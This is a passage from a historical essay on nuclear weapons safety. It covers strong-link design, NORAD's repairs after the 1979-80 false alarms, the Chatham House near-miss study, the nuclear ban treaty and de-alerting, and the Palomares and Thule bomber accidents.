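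Using separate parts also makes testing feasible. By the usual statistical rule, about 3,000 tests without a failure are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a part fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Showing a rate of one in a million directly would take about three million such tests, and Wolfgang points out that even tens of thousands of parts would be far more than the weapons require.

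This works only if the strong links fail independently. If one accident in 10,000 damaged both links in the same way and opened them together, the overall risk would be about one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit, even though each link would still pass its own test. The break-up at Goldsboro defeated several safeguards at once. The newer design reduces this problem by separating the links and adding a weak link, but the one-in-a-million figure is still a calculation based on assumptions, and there have been far too few accidents to measure it.

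### Why the repairs took so long

Walske's limits applied only to new weapons and to old ones that came in for refurbishment, so thousands of older weapons could stay in service without meeting them. Sandia developed the strong-link design in 1972, and weapons that used it began entering the stockpile in 1977.

In late 1974, Sandia's engineers formally questioned the safety of air-delivered weapons on quick-reaction alert, in what Stevens calls the Fowler letter. A joint review with the Pentagon followed in 1975 and 1976. According to the National Security Archive's summary of Brodie's history, the review found that nobody could predict the point at which any weapon in the stockpile might produce a nuclear detonation in certain abnormal environments, or even calculate "how 'unsafe' a weapon was".

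Because no accidental nuclear detonation had occurred, senior officials decided they could do more studies and make improvements as better weapons became available, rather than replace the entire stockpile. Sandia's experts found this "laissez-faire" attitude disturbing.

Officials had a practical case for moving gradually, since replacing every weapon at once would have been enormously expensive and many older ones were due to be retired anyway. But they also treated the fact that nobody had been hurt as a reason for less urgency, even though near-misses are supposed to serve as warnings. The lack of a detonation was weak evidence that waiting was safe. As with the twenty-three weapons that had survived direct fires, the record was compatible with a risk thousands of times above Walske's limit.

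Sandia then studied which weapons to retire or modify. It marked four for "time urgent" attention: the B28 and B53 bombs, the Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missile and the Genie air-to-air rocket. The Defense Department accepted the recommendations "in principle" in 1979. Brodie credited the resulting changes with making the stockpile safer, but all four weapons were still a concern when he wrote in the mid-1980s.

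In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee set up an outside panel under the physicist Sidney Drell to examine the safety of nuclear weapons. According to *Nuclear weapon safety*, the panel found that most weapons would need changes to meet modern criteria unless they were retired, and that some still lacked enough data for a credible analysis. The panel recommended strong-link safety for every weapon. It also wanted aircraft bombs and cruise missiles to have fire-resistant cores and a conventional explosive that is harder to set off by accident.

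At about that time only 52 per cent of the stockpile had the newer system. The panel was most concerned about the warhead of the SRAM-A, a missile carried by strategic bombers, because bombers are exposed to fires on the ground. Stevens had been in an internal dispute over this warhead since 1988. Engineers had recognised the general problem, set a standard and designed a remedy by the early 1970s, but they could not make the armed services adopt it quickly.

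### Did accidents lead to coded locks?

Another well-known safeguard, the Permissive Action Link (originally called the Prescribed Action Link), is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. It was introduced mainly to control who could use a weapon, rather than as a response to Goldsboro, although it appeared at about the same time as that accident.

Stevens separates nuclear safety, which concerns accidents, from "use control", which concerns unauthorised use. He dates the first work on the locks to about 1960 and discusses it in connection with American weapons deployed in NATO countries, so the work seems to have started before the bomber crashed. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, some of which were on allied aircraft and missiles. The order did not cover the SAC bombers that had been having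 the accidents.

Worries about custody and accidents overlapped. In March 1958, after a nuclear mishap at an American base in Morocco, a US official in Europe warned that accidents would become more likely as the continent became "saturated with nuclear stockpiles". Carlson's survey also listed an "overzealous" officer among the hazards. But a coded lock does little to prevent the crossed-wire accidents that worried Parker Jones unless it also blocks stray current, which is the job of a strong link. The timing and the first deployments suggest that custody in Europe was the main reason for the locks.

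### What changed at NORAD

The repairs to the warning system were much quicker. Some were under way within days of the June 1980 alarms, and Hart and Goldwater could report most of the important ones by October:

| Weakness | Repair |
|---|---|
| NORAD tested software on its live computers | A separate test facility, partly operating from 29 September 1980 |
| A fault could change a message during preparation | Checking codes and programs that traced the message from input to transmission |
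| Line checks used the format of an attack warning | A new format that reported only the condition of the line |
| NORAD could not see what it was sending | A display of outgoing messages and an alarm for any that reported missiles |
| SAC started its bombers' engines on any indication of attack | In most conditions, the duty officer first compared NORAD's data with data direct from the sensors |

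NORAD had requested the separate test facility without success before November 1979. The request was approved quickly afterwards, which shows how much a shock can raise an old request's priority.

The checking codes included a cyclic redundancy check. The sender calculates a code from a message's contents and attaches it. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a different result means that the message changed on the way. This catches an error only if the sender calculates the code before the error enters. If NORAD's multiplexer had replaced the zeros with 2s and then calculated a code, the false message would have passed, so the engineers also compared the finished message with the original data.

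SAC's new rule did more than the other repairs to prevent an unnecessary alert. It would probably have stopped the crews from starting their engines in June 1980, because the sensors showed no attack, but it would not have helped in October 1979, when the error came from a radar.

After the first June alarm, SAC, NORAD and the Pentagon's command centre also set up a permanent telephone conference. Officers were to take only basic precautions until NORAD's commander determined that the country was under attack, according to a Pentagon fact sheet described by the National Security Archive.

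The engineers also checked more than 3,000 wires, and four separate analyses ruled out tarnish as the cause of the chip's failure. But the wider system improved slowly. GAO found in 1985 that the computers at NORAD and other commands still processed data differently, so mismatched displays did not always mean that one was reporting a false attack.

Officials were learning under some outside pressure, since newspapers had reported the alarms and two senators were asking questions. Inside the government, Brown had told Carter, "I consider the situation to be very serious", in a memo quoted by the National Security Archive. According to Odom (1980), in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*, Carter's domestic adviser, Stuart Eizenstat, also saw a political advantage in such a study because it might help for the White House to appear to be in charge. The public did not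 force particular repairs, but officials knew that another false alarm could become a political problem in an election year.

### Messages between Washington and Moscow

Even after the repairs at NORAD, Soviet officers could still misunderstand an American alert. The two governments already had a secret arrangement for this, made before the alarms. A protocol of 30 September 1976, which took effect the following March, created six short messages for the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Each message was the code word ATOM and a number, and both sides held the full text in advance.

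The first message reported an accidental or unauthorised incident with a possible nuclear detonation. The second reported that warning systems had detected unidentified objects, and the third that something was interfering with those systems. The fourth reported that a missile without a nuclear weapon had gone off course. The last two concerned unexplained nuclear incidents, either asking the other side for an explanation or offering one to keep it from misinterpreting the sender's actions.

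The codes saved time. According to the Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977), a short emergency message could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval, but translating an official Soviet message had typically taken about ten. A submarine-launched missile might arrive in less than ten minutes.

The second message would have suited the October 1979 radar alarm. But outgoing messages needed the president's approval, and Odom recorded that officers had not brought in Carter's most senior advisers that night. None of the six messages clearly covered false alarms in which a computer falsely reported an attack. An American official could perhaps have used the sixth to explain why bombers were starting their engines, but there is no evidence that either government used the codes in 1979 or 1980.

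The protocol seems to have remained secret until the Carter Library released it in 2013, according to the National Security Archive. The governments could still use it, but because it was secret, outsiders could not ask why Brezhnev had learned of NORAD's error from the press when a direct channel existed.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent offices that exchange notices of missile launches and other military information. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) write that several close calls in earlier decades shaped the context of the agreement, which is a much weaker claim than that the NORAD alarms caused it. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who promoted the idea, had both sat on the committee that received Hart and Goldwater's report, so they had good reason to know about the alarms. It is plausible that the alarms had some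 influence, but their effect is hard to isolate because of the seven-year gap and the many other crises of the period.

The centres address only some of the earlier dangers. Advance notice of the Soviet exercise in March 1980 might have spared American officers a threat assessment conference, but it would not have prevented a false alarm caused by a faulty chip. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the centres have proved valuable as a reliable channel, though they acknowledge that the centres' contribution is hard to measure.

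### Can secretive organisations learn from near-misses?

Scott Sagan regards the false alarms as "normal accidents", which complicated systems will occasionally produce however careful their staff are. He thinks defence officials are reluctant to learn from such events and have persuaded themselves that the system is "foolproof". In his view, blaming a cheap chip let officials avoid learning about their own organisation.

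The record of repairs is a reasonable objection to the strongest form of this argument. Besides replacing a chip, NORAD changed the format that had allowed the chip to do damage, let its staff see their own messages, and supported a new rule at SAC. The strong-link design is an even better example of learning, because it was meant to protect weapons in accidents nobody had anticipated. Sandia's engineers also had personal reasons to care about old mistakes. Stevens explains that they often spent their whole careers there and remained responsible for weapons they had designed years before. Military officers and Pentagon appointees moved on much sooner.

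Sagan's argument explains the delays better than it explains the inventions. Secrecy and rivalry hindered learning inside the government. Carlson had trouble getting accident data even though Sandia designed the weapons' safety devices. Sandia's culture also emphasized delivery schedules, and Stevens was proud that it had never missed a date. To prevent an event that had never happened, the armed services would have to spend money on safer warheads or accept fewer weapons on alert. This gave them a reason to accept Sandia's advice in principle and postpone acting on it.

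NORAD's first repairs after November 1979 also support Sagan to some extent. In March 1980 General Hartinger wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition, but less than three months later his command sent out false warnings for a different reason. He was right about the test data, which did not get into the live warning system again, but his staff had fixed the known fault without finding the related weakness in their messages. They did better after June, when they had two different failures to compare and senators were asking about both.

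Insiders found it much harder to change the decisions that made these systems dangerous. In the autumn of 1979, Odom objected to the option of launching land-based missiles while under attack. He wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to tell American leaders when such an attack was happening. He added that the missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos", according to the National Security Archive (2019). Odom had experienced a false alarm firsthand and worked in the White House, but the option stayed in the war plan.

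Brodie found a similar limit in weapons engineering. He concluded that as long as the Pentagon insisted on keeping assembled weapons on combat-ready systems, nobody could claim to be taking every possible action to make them safe. Sandia could design safer weapons, but it could not decide how many needed to be ready or how quickly they had to be usable. Brodie's history was secret, and outsiders could not read his conclusion for more than twenty-five years.

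## What did disclosure decades later achieve?

By the time historians could describe most of these near-misses in detail, Strategic Air Command and the Soviet Union no longer existed, so disclosure came too late to change how they handled their weapons. Diplomats from countries without nuclear weapons made the most use of it, as part of the humanitarian initiative, a campaign that began in about 2010 and argued against nuclear weapons because of what they do to people. The old incidents helped them show that a nuclear explosion could happen without anyone intending it. This argument appears in the conclusions of two international conferences and, briefly, in the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. But it was a minor part of their case, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

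### What Chatham House counted as near use

*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), from the London research institute Chatham House, was the campaign's main source on near-misses. It described thirteen incidents between 1962 and 2002. Switzerland and Austria supported the project, and the authors thanked Ireland, Mexico and Norway for backing Chatham House's wider nuclear work. Norway, Mexico and Austria also hosted the initiative's three big conferences. So governments that wanted to make a case against nuclear weapons had helped produce some of the evidence for it, though the authors drew largely on declassified documents, published testimony and interviews that other researchers could check.

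They looked for cases in which someone contemplated using nuclear weapons and use "nearly occurred owing to misjudgment and misperception". They left out weapon accidents, which Eric Schlosser had recently covered, so Goldsboro does not appear. They also left out the Berlin crisis of 1961, in which they thought both sides were hedging deliberately rather than misreading each other. Grouped by what went wrong, their cases look like this:

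| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| Equipment falsely indicated a missile attack | NORAD, November 1979 and June 1980; the Petrov alarm, 1983 |
| Officers misread, or might have misread, a harmless event | Able Archer, 1983; a Norwegian research rocket, 1995 |
| Someone sent a false warning | The Penkovsky signal, November 1962 |
| A war or crisis might have escalated | Three episodes of the Cuban missile crisis, 1962; the Arab–Israeli war, 1973; Kargil, 1999; Kashmir, 2001–02 |
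| Leaders lost control of the command system | The attempted Soviet coup, 1991 |

Some of these cases were less dangerous than "nearly used" suggests. According to a former aide, the Israeli defence minister asked Prime Minister Golda Meir during the 1973 war to authorise preparations for a nuclear "demonstration", and she refused. A leader rejecting a dangerous proposal is political control working as it should.

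*Too Close for Comfort* is best known for its claim that individuals, "often in disobedience of protocol and political guidance", have several times saved the day. Its account of the Penkovsky signal is a reason for caution, because in that case the man who followed protocol didn't cause a nuclear crisis either. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States, had a telephone code for warning that a Soviet attack was imminent. The calls came after his arrest. Gervase Cowell, the British intelligence chief in Moscow, guessed that the Soviets had broken the code, and he broke the rules by not telling London. Penkovsky's CIA handler also received the signal and passed it on as he was supposed to. His superiors made further checks, and the worst result was that the Soviets caught and expelled an American diplomat.

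Petrov is the other main example of disobedience, and the study is inconsistent about him. In one chapter he reports the alarm to his superiors as false, and in another he breaks protocol by not reporting it. Petrov said he reported it as false, and judging such warnings was part of his job.

The paper also makes mistakes about NORAD. It repeats the story of the exercise tape, and it places Brzezinski's doubtful 3 a.m. call in June 1980 in one chapter and in 1979 in another. But it also quotes Senator Charles Percy, a witness whom most accounts leave out. Percy was at NORAD's headquarters during the November 1979 alarm, and he told a Senate hearing in 1982 that "panic broke out" for what must have been six minutes. NORAD's briefers had told Senator Hart that they doubted the warning almost from the start. Percy was a visitor remembering an event more than two years old, so he is not the best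 witness to what the duty officers believed, but his memory is a reason to doubt that the command post was as calm as the official accounts imply.

The number thirteen depends on which cases are included. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016), a shorter list for the Chatham House website, has twelve. In a chapter on assessing nuclear risk from case studies, Bennett separates twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons or might have considered it from thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation. This seems better, because a minister's proposal and a faulty chip call for different remedies.

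Lewis and colleagues did not claim their list was complete. They found no reported case in China and knew very little about North Korea, and warned that this could reflect secrecy rather than safety. They also thought it unfair to regard the United States and Britain as especially careless just because those governments had released more information.

### What the study concluded about risk

Lewis and colleagues define risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. Since the probability of accidental nuclear use is above zero and the consequences would be catastrophic, they conclude that the risk is high.

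This argument moves too quickly from "above zero" to "high". Suppose a nuclear war would kill 100 million people. If the chance of one is one in 1,000 each year, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year. If the chance is one in a million, it is 100 deaths a year. Both probabilities are above zero, but they would justify very different amounts of effort and sacrifice. The thirteen cases are good evidence that accidental war is possible, but they can't show which probability is closer to the truth. The paper accepts that nobody will ever be able to quantify how close the world has come.

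They were also more careful about trends than some of their readers. The Taipei Times (2014) reported that they had concluded the risk of catastrophic accidents "appears to be rising". In fact, they wrote that *perceived* nuclear risk was rising, partly because more countries had the weapons and partly because of new research on famine after a nuclear war. They thought it was impossible to say whether near-misses had become more common, because nobody knows how many there have been.

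Their recommendations were mostly about giving people more time and better information:

- Lower the alert levels of nuclear forces, and adopt policies of not using nuclear weapons first.
- Hold regular talks between the military officers and officials of rival states.
- Avoid large military exercises when tensions are high.
- Bring more people into nuclear decisions, perhaps through a "nuclear jury" that represents society better than a small group of officials does.
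- Train the people who handle nuclear weapons in the effects of those weapons, which few of them have any experience of now that testing has largely stopped.

The paper did not recommend a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and stated that it was not intended to undermine current nuclear policies. The governments that supported the work drew a more radical conclusion from the same incidents.

### Near-misses at Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

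The first conference met in Oslo in March 2013, with 128 states taking part. In his *Opening Statement at Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, focused on the consequences of nuclear weapons. The danger he named was that someone would use one or a few of them "intentionally". His main conclusion, in *Chair’s summary Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), was that no state or international body could deal adequately with the emergency that would follow a detonation.

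Accidents became more prominent afterwards. In July 2013, Eide wrote in his *Foreword to Report from the Conference on the Humanitarian Impact* that a growing number of nuclear-armed states left more room for "mishap or misunderstanding", and that a weapon could go off accidentally. Newspapers published the Jones memo on Goldsboro seven weeks later, so the campaign didn't need the newly disclosed documents to raise the subject, but they gave it specific cases to cite.

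The second conference met in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014, with 146 states. Its programme, *Second Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014), lists 24 talks, including the opening testimonies of people from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Other speakers covered radiation, climate, infrastructure and hunger. Three talks dealt with how a weapon might come to explode. Bruce Blair spoke about proliferation, cyber warfare and terrorism, Patricia Lewis and Heather Williams presented the Chatham House study two months before its publication, and Schlosser appeared by video.

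In the *Chair's Summary* (2014) of the conference, the Mexican chair devoted two of his seven conclusions to risk. He attributed a growing danger to proliferation, cyber-attacks, human error and terrorism, and added that higher combat readiness made "accidental, mistaken, unauthorized or intentional use" more likely. He mentioned no past incident. Most of the causes he listed were recent, so a bomber crash in 1961 or a false alarm in 1979 is only indirect evidence for them. He ended by calling for a legally binding instrument, arguing that states have eliminated other weapons after outlawing them.

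The Vienna conference followed in December 2014, with 158 states attending. Reif (2015) notes in *Nuclear Impact Meeting Is Largest Yet* that it covered a broader range of subjects than the earlier two. Two of the main conclusions in Austria's *Report and Summary of Findings of the Conference* (2014) were again about risk, this time out of eight. The Austrian hosts listed the vulnerability of command networks to human error and cyber-attack, high alert levels, forward deployment and the modernisation of arsenals, and wrote that "these risks increase over time."

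That sentence is true if it means that the chance of at least one accident grows the longer the weapons exist. At a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, for example, that chance is about 10 per cent over ten years and about 40 per cent over fifty. The Chatham House study does not support the other reading, that each year is more dangerous than the one before.

Global Issues' *‘Humanitarian Diplomacy’ Fights Nukes* (2013) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) had all stayed away from Oslo without giving reasons. Vienna was the first of the conferences that the United States attended, according to the Arms Control Association's *Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons Conference in Vienna*. Britain also attended, and its ambassador, Susan le Jeune d'Allegeershecque (2014), agreed in *UK intervention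 at the Vienna Conference* that the use of nuclear weapons could have devastating humanitarian consequences. More evidence about burns and famine could therefore hardly change her government's mind on that point. The remaining dispute was over how likely such use was and whether deterrence made it less likely, and the near-misses are relevant to both questions.

### From a pledge to a treaty

At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria promised to work to "stigmatise, prohibit, and eliminate" nuclear weapons. It cited their "unacceptable humanitarian consequences and other associated risks", according to an article by the European Leadership Network. Those risks included the near-misses. Other states endorsed the promise, and in May 2015 it became the Humanitarian Pledge, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Third Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons, Vienna 2014*.

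A UN negotiating conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017, and it came into force on 22 January 2021. According to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*, it bans developing, testing, producing, possessing, transferring, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. Its preamble mentions the risk of a detonation "by accident, miscalculation or design", which broadly describes Goldsboro, the false alarms and Able Archer but names none of them. The treaty also requires help for victims and the clean-up of contaminated land, duties that come from the evidence about Hiroshima, Nagasaki and nuclear testing.

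The treaty's first Review Conference took place in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. By then the treaty had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report. Another 46 countries came as observers, so nearly 150 governments took part in some form.

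Their most concrete decision was to set up a UN programme that will match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help. They postponed a trust fund for the same purpose. They also asked the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, and warned that artificial intelligence in command and early-warning systems could raise the danger. The experience of 1979 to 1983 supports this request, since people caught errors made by computers and satellites. But human control may not be enough, because a person also ordered SAC's crews to start their engines.

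An obvious criticism of the treaty is that it binds only countries that have no nuclear weapons to give up. Every near-miss in the Chatham House study involved forces that belong, or belonged, to a state outside the treaty. Supporters hope that growing stigma around nuclear weapons will put pressure on the states that have them. Melissa Parke of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons told reporters that the conference had already influenced those states, citing a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and an expanded French law on compensation for test victims. Both could be achievements, but neither reduces the danger of a false alarm.

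Nuclear arsenals are moving away from disarmament. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) quotes the president of the General Assembly as saying that more than 12,000 warheads remain and that the total is expected to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

### The argument from luck

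Nuclear-armed states can reply that they have managed these weapons for eighty years without a catastrophe. Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist and one of the authors of the Chatham House study, has written about how experts misremember nuclear history. The study's answer to the reply has roughly these steps:

1. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.
2. Good control or successful deterrence could explain this, but so could luck.
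3. In some incidents, the good outcome depended on something that the system of control did not guarantee.
4. The absence of a nuclear war therefore doesn't show that control was adequate.

The second step is sound, and the record proves little about the risk. If the annual risk were constant, 81 years without nuclear use in war would rule out only a risk above about 3.6 per cent a year, with 95 per cent confidence. At that level, nuclear use in war would be more likely than not within twenty years. The record is also compatible with a risk thousands of times smaller.

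The third step is the controversial one. According to the paper, Petrov was covering another officer's shift and had a scientific background that regular operators lacked. A different officer might have confirmed the alarm. But the paper also accepts that somebody higher up might have reached the same conclusion as Petrov, in which case his being on duty mattered less.

Four Soviet submarines near Cuba in October 1962 are a stronger example. According to Lewis and Aghlani, the crews of all four could launch a nuclear attack without permission from Moscow. The United States had told the Soviet government that it planned to use practice depth charges, but the message never reached the submarines. If the crews had mistaken the charges for a real attack, nobody ashore could have stopped them from responding with nuclear weapons.

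Goldsboro is also a good example, although the study excludes it. The subtitle of Schlosser's *Command and Control* refers to "the Illusion of Safety". Switches of the type that stopped Weapon 1 from detonating had a record of operating by mistake, and the crew could not have known that this one wouldn't do so that night.

Lewis and colleagues add that people tend to forget near-misses because nothing happened, which makes organisations overconfident. Aghlani, who co-wrote the study *Too Close for Comfort*, asks in an article of the same title how long the world can depend on "people making the right calls".

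### Do false alarms show that the safeguards work?

A defender of the present system can use the same incidents to argue the opposite, that each false alarm tests the safeguards and they have passed every time. Hart and Goldwater concluded something close to this in 1980. It is a better argument than pointing to the absence of nuclear war, because it relies on occasions when something went wrong.

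The danger from false alarms depends on how often a serious one occurs and how often the safeguards fail to catch it. People who find the near-misses frightening tend to look at how often they occur, while defenders of the system look at how often someone catches them. There is little evidence on how often serious false alarms are caught. Four of the Chatham House cases were false warnings of a missile attack, counting the research rocket that Russian radar operators mistook for an American Trident missile in 1995. If the safeguards had only a 50% chance of catching each such warning, they would still catch all four one time in sixteen. American duty officers also dealt with many lesser alarms, but those were much easier to recognise as harmless.

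Safeguards can fail together, as several did at Goldsboro, although the defence is right that a false alarm is a long way from a war. In August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a B-52 without noticing that they carried nuclear warheads. The first crew failed to check the missiles properly, and three other groups that were supposed to check them did not follow the procedure either. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and nobody noticed for 36 hours that the warheads were missing.

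An explosion was unlikely in this case, which has been classed as "sloppy practice" rather than near use and cited to show that such problems did not end with the Cold War. The defence secretary, Robert Gates, went to Minot and told the staff that there was "simply no room for error". In 2013 the base received a "D" for its safety record, and 17 officers lost their authority to launch missiles.

### How much did the near-misses add?

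The treaty would probably exist without the near-misses. The campaign was under way before the Jones memo appeared, the Oslo conference drew 128 states with an agenda about consequences, and the old incidents took up about an eighth of the talks at Nayarit. Survivors could describe what a nuclear explosion had done to them, and scientists could estimate how many people would starve after a regional war, but a near-miss has no victims to testify. At the Review Conference, Vietnam's ambassador proposed putting science and survivors' testimony "front and centre", and the delegates' main practical decision concerned people harmed by nuclear tests.

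But the near-misses helped campaigners answer the case for deterrence, which evidence about suffering could not do. A government can agree that nuclear war would be horrible and still keep nuclear weapons because it believes deterrence will prevent one. To answer this, campaigners had to show that the weapons might explode even if nobody wanted them to. They seem to have understood this. In a press release from Nayarit, carried by the Los Alamos Study Group (2014), Liv Tørres gave three reasons for a ban: the horrific impact, the impossibility of responding, and a "significant" risk of detonation. Alexander Kmentt, who organised the Vienna conference, likewise listed the risks alongside consequences, legality and morality, and thought that together they challenged the logic of deterrence.

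### Keeping missiles ready to launch

The near-misses are more central to the campaign against keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes. Its supporters want to lower alert levels, or "de-alert", without waiting for disarmament. In 2014 the United States and Russia each had about 900 warheads on full alert, according to figures that Lewis and colleagues cite.

Blair, the former launch officer, argued for de-alerting at both Nayarit and Vienna. In his Vienna talk, *Lowering the Nuclear Threshold* (2014), he warned against "hair-trigger launch readiness" but admitted that the risks of nuclear use are hard to estimate. The following April, Global Zero, the disarmament group he co-founded, published a commission's report on de-alerting. Austria also listed de-alerting among the opportunities that states should take "now", and UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon said that keeping forces on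 alert "increases the likelihood of accidents" (quoted in Hall, *‘Their Weapons Possess Them’*).

The case for de-alerting is strongest for false warnings. In November 1979, June 1980, September 1983 and January 1995, more time would have let officers check other sensors or wait to see whether the supposed missiles arrived. De-alerting would have helped much less in the Indian and Pakistani crises, where the danger was that fighting might escalate. Pakistan also reportedly keeps its warheads apart from its missiles already.

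Some forms of de-alerting give leaders more time than others. Since the end of the Cold War, American and Russian missiles have been aimed at the open ocean by default, and Lewis and colleagues suggest that other countries do the same. This limits the damage if a missile launches by itself. It would not help if leaders believed a false warning, because they would choose real targets before firing. Storing warheads apart from missiles would give leaders much more time, but it would also make the weapons slower to use, as Lewis and colleagues acknowledge.

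Able Archer illustrates a further difficulty. A country that had taken its missiles off alert might want to put them back on alert in a crisis, and its rival could interpret this as preparation for an attack. Inspections and advance agreements might reduce that danger, but they would require the two governments to cooperate. The study suggested a quicker route, in which leaders would make simultaneous statements like those of 1991–92 on short-range nuclear weapons. Either way, the decision belongs to the nuclear-armed states. According to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals 13 ‘disturbing’ nuclear near-misses*, the study was presented to a preparatory committee of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a meeting that such states attend. But neither the humanitarian conferences nor the ban treaty could make a nuclear-armed government take any missiles off alert.

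## Was it secrecy, delay or the lack of harm that kept the policy window shut?

Some nuclear emergencies did change policy. In January 1968 the United States took the nuclear weapons off its airborne alert bombers the day after one crashed in Greenland. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow had set up a direct line and agreed to stop most kinds of nuclear testing. Compared with these events, Goldsboro, the false alarms and Able Archer were more secret, came to light later or did less visible harm. Each of these differences only partly explains the weak response. In the events that changed policy, a remedy was also already available and somebody had the power to insist on it.

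### Palomares, 1966

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker at 31,000 feet over the Spanish coast. The B-52 had flown from Seymour Johnson Air Force Base in North Carolina, like the bomber that broke up over Goldsboro. The collision killed all four men on the tanker and three of the seven on the bomber. Three of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs fell on land around the village of Palomares, and the fourth fell into the Mediterranean. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs on land went off on impact. Searchers found the third nearly intact, although the National Security Archive says the explosives in all three went off. The wind spread plutonium over about 2.6 square kilometres of houses, woods and tomato fields.

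The 1966 Palomares accident could not have been kept secret. Newspapers carried the story the next day, and by 20 January it was on the front pages of the New York Times and the Washington Post. The US Navy took 80 days to recover the bomb that fell into the sea, although a local fisherman, Francisco Simó Orts, had seen it come down. On 8 March the American ambassador and a Spanish minister swam in front of reporters to show that the water was safe.

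Francisco Franco's dictatorship in Spain acted before there was much public protest. Four days after the crash, it cited Palomares as evidence that NATO's use of the airstrip at Gibraltar, the British territory that Spain claims, was dangerous. It announced that NATO aircraft could no longer cross Spain on the way there. The collision had nothing to do with Gibraltar, so the government was attaching an old demand to a new event, much as Kingdon would predict. On 25 January the United States said it would stop flying nuclear weapons over Spain, and on 29 January Spain formally banned such flights. About 600 people demonstrated outside the American embassy the following week.

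*Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (Unredacted, 2013), which introduces a declassified State Department history of the two accidents, reports that Spain refused to lift the ban on nuclear flights and considered resuming them "out of the question" for the foreseeable future.

Airborne alert continued on a smaller scale. In 1966 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara proposed cutting the flights because missiles had taken over much of the bombers' work, the early-warning radars were fully operational, and the cut would save $123 million a year. SAC and the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected, and the two sides settled on four bombers a day instead of twelve.

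### Thule, 1968

SAC used one of the remaining bombers to watch the American radar at Thule in northern Greenland, which gave early warning of Soviet missiles. If NORAD lost contact with the base, the crew circling above could report whether the Soviets had attacked it or communications had failed. SAC did not tell civilian officials in Washington about this assignment because it thought they did not need to know.

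On 21 January 1968, foam cushions that a crewman had laid over a heating vent caught fire. The crew could not put the fire out and abandoned the aircraft. One of the seven men died. The bomber hit the sea ice about seven and a half miles from the base, and the conventional explosives in all four of its hydrogen bombs went off, scattering radioactive debris over the ice.

The Pentagon announced the crash the next day and, according to the State Department's official history, said that the aircraft carried nuclear weapons but that they were unarmed, so there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. The Air Force had also described the Goldsboro bombs as "unarmed", but this time the assurance did much less to settle the matter, because Denmark, which governed Greenland, did not allow nuclear weapons on its territory and was less than 48 hours from a general election. The American ambassador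 warned that "repercussions in Denmark may be severe". Within hours the foreign minister, and then Prime Minister Jens Otto Krag, declared that no aircraft carrying nuclear weapons could fly over Greenland.

American bombers had in fact been carrying nuclear weapons over Greenland for years. Nukestrat's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*, by the nuclear researcher Hans Kristensen (2004), estimates that four to eight nuclear bombs were in Greenland's airspace at any time for almost a decade. The American embassy urged Washington to stress that the bomber had been "diverted" to Thule in an emergency. This became the official story, but it was false, because the bomber's mission was to watch Thule.

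The Danes also influenced the clean-up. According to the Military.com article *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026), the Americans wanted to leave the wreckage where it was. Danish scientists insisted that the Americans remove all of it, and they agreed because the future of the base was probably at stake. Workers scraped up the blackened snow and ice in darkness and extreme cold, and the last tank of waste left for the United States in September.

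After four months of talks the two governments reached a new agreement. Washington tried to keep its rights to fly nuclear weapons over Greenland and store them there, but it had to accept that both would require "prior consultations".

### Why airborne alert ended so quickly

SAC ordered the weapons off the alert aircraft on 22 January, the day after the crash, which was too soon for a protest movement, hearing or negotiation to have produced the order. A better explanation, from Unredacted, is that senior defence officials had been trying to end the programme for several years and the crash at Thule gave them the opportunity.

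This is close to a textbook policy window, except that nearly everything happened inside the government and American voters played little part. The crash revealed the problem, and the remedy was ready because McNamara had proposed much of it two years earlier. Danish anger gave politicians a motive to act and left SAC with a weak case for flights that were expensive and no longer essential.

How much credit the accidents deserve is therefore debatable. Airborne alert was already in decline, and McNamara or a successor might have ended it within a few years anyway. The Thule crash probably decided when it ended and made another compromise impossible. Thule's timing, only two years after Palomares, also helped, because policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates. DeLeo and colleagues add that the experience of nearby jurisdictions can also count. After Palomares, for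 instance, the Philippine foreign secretary called for a new treaty to restrict American military flights over his country.

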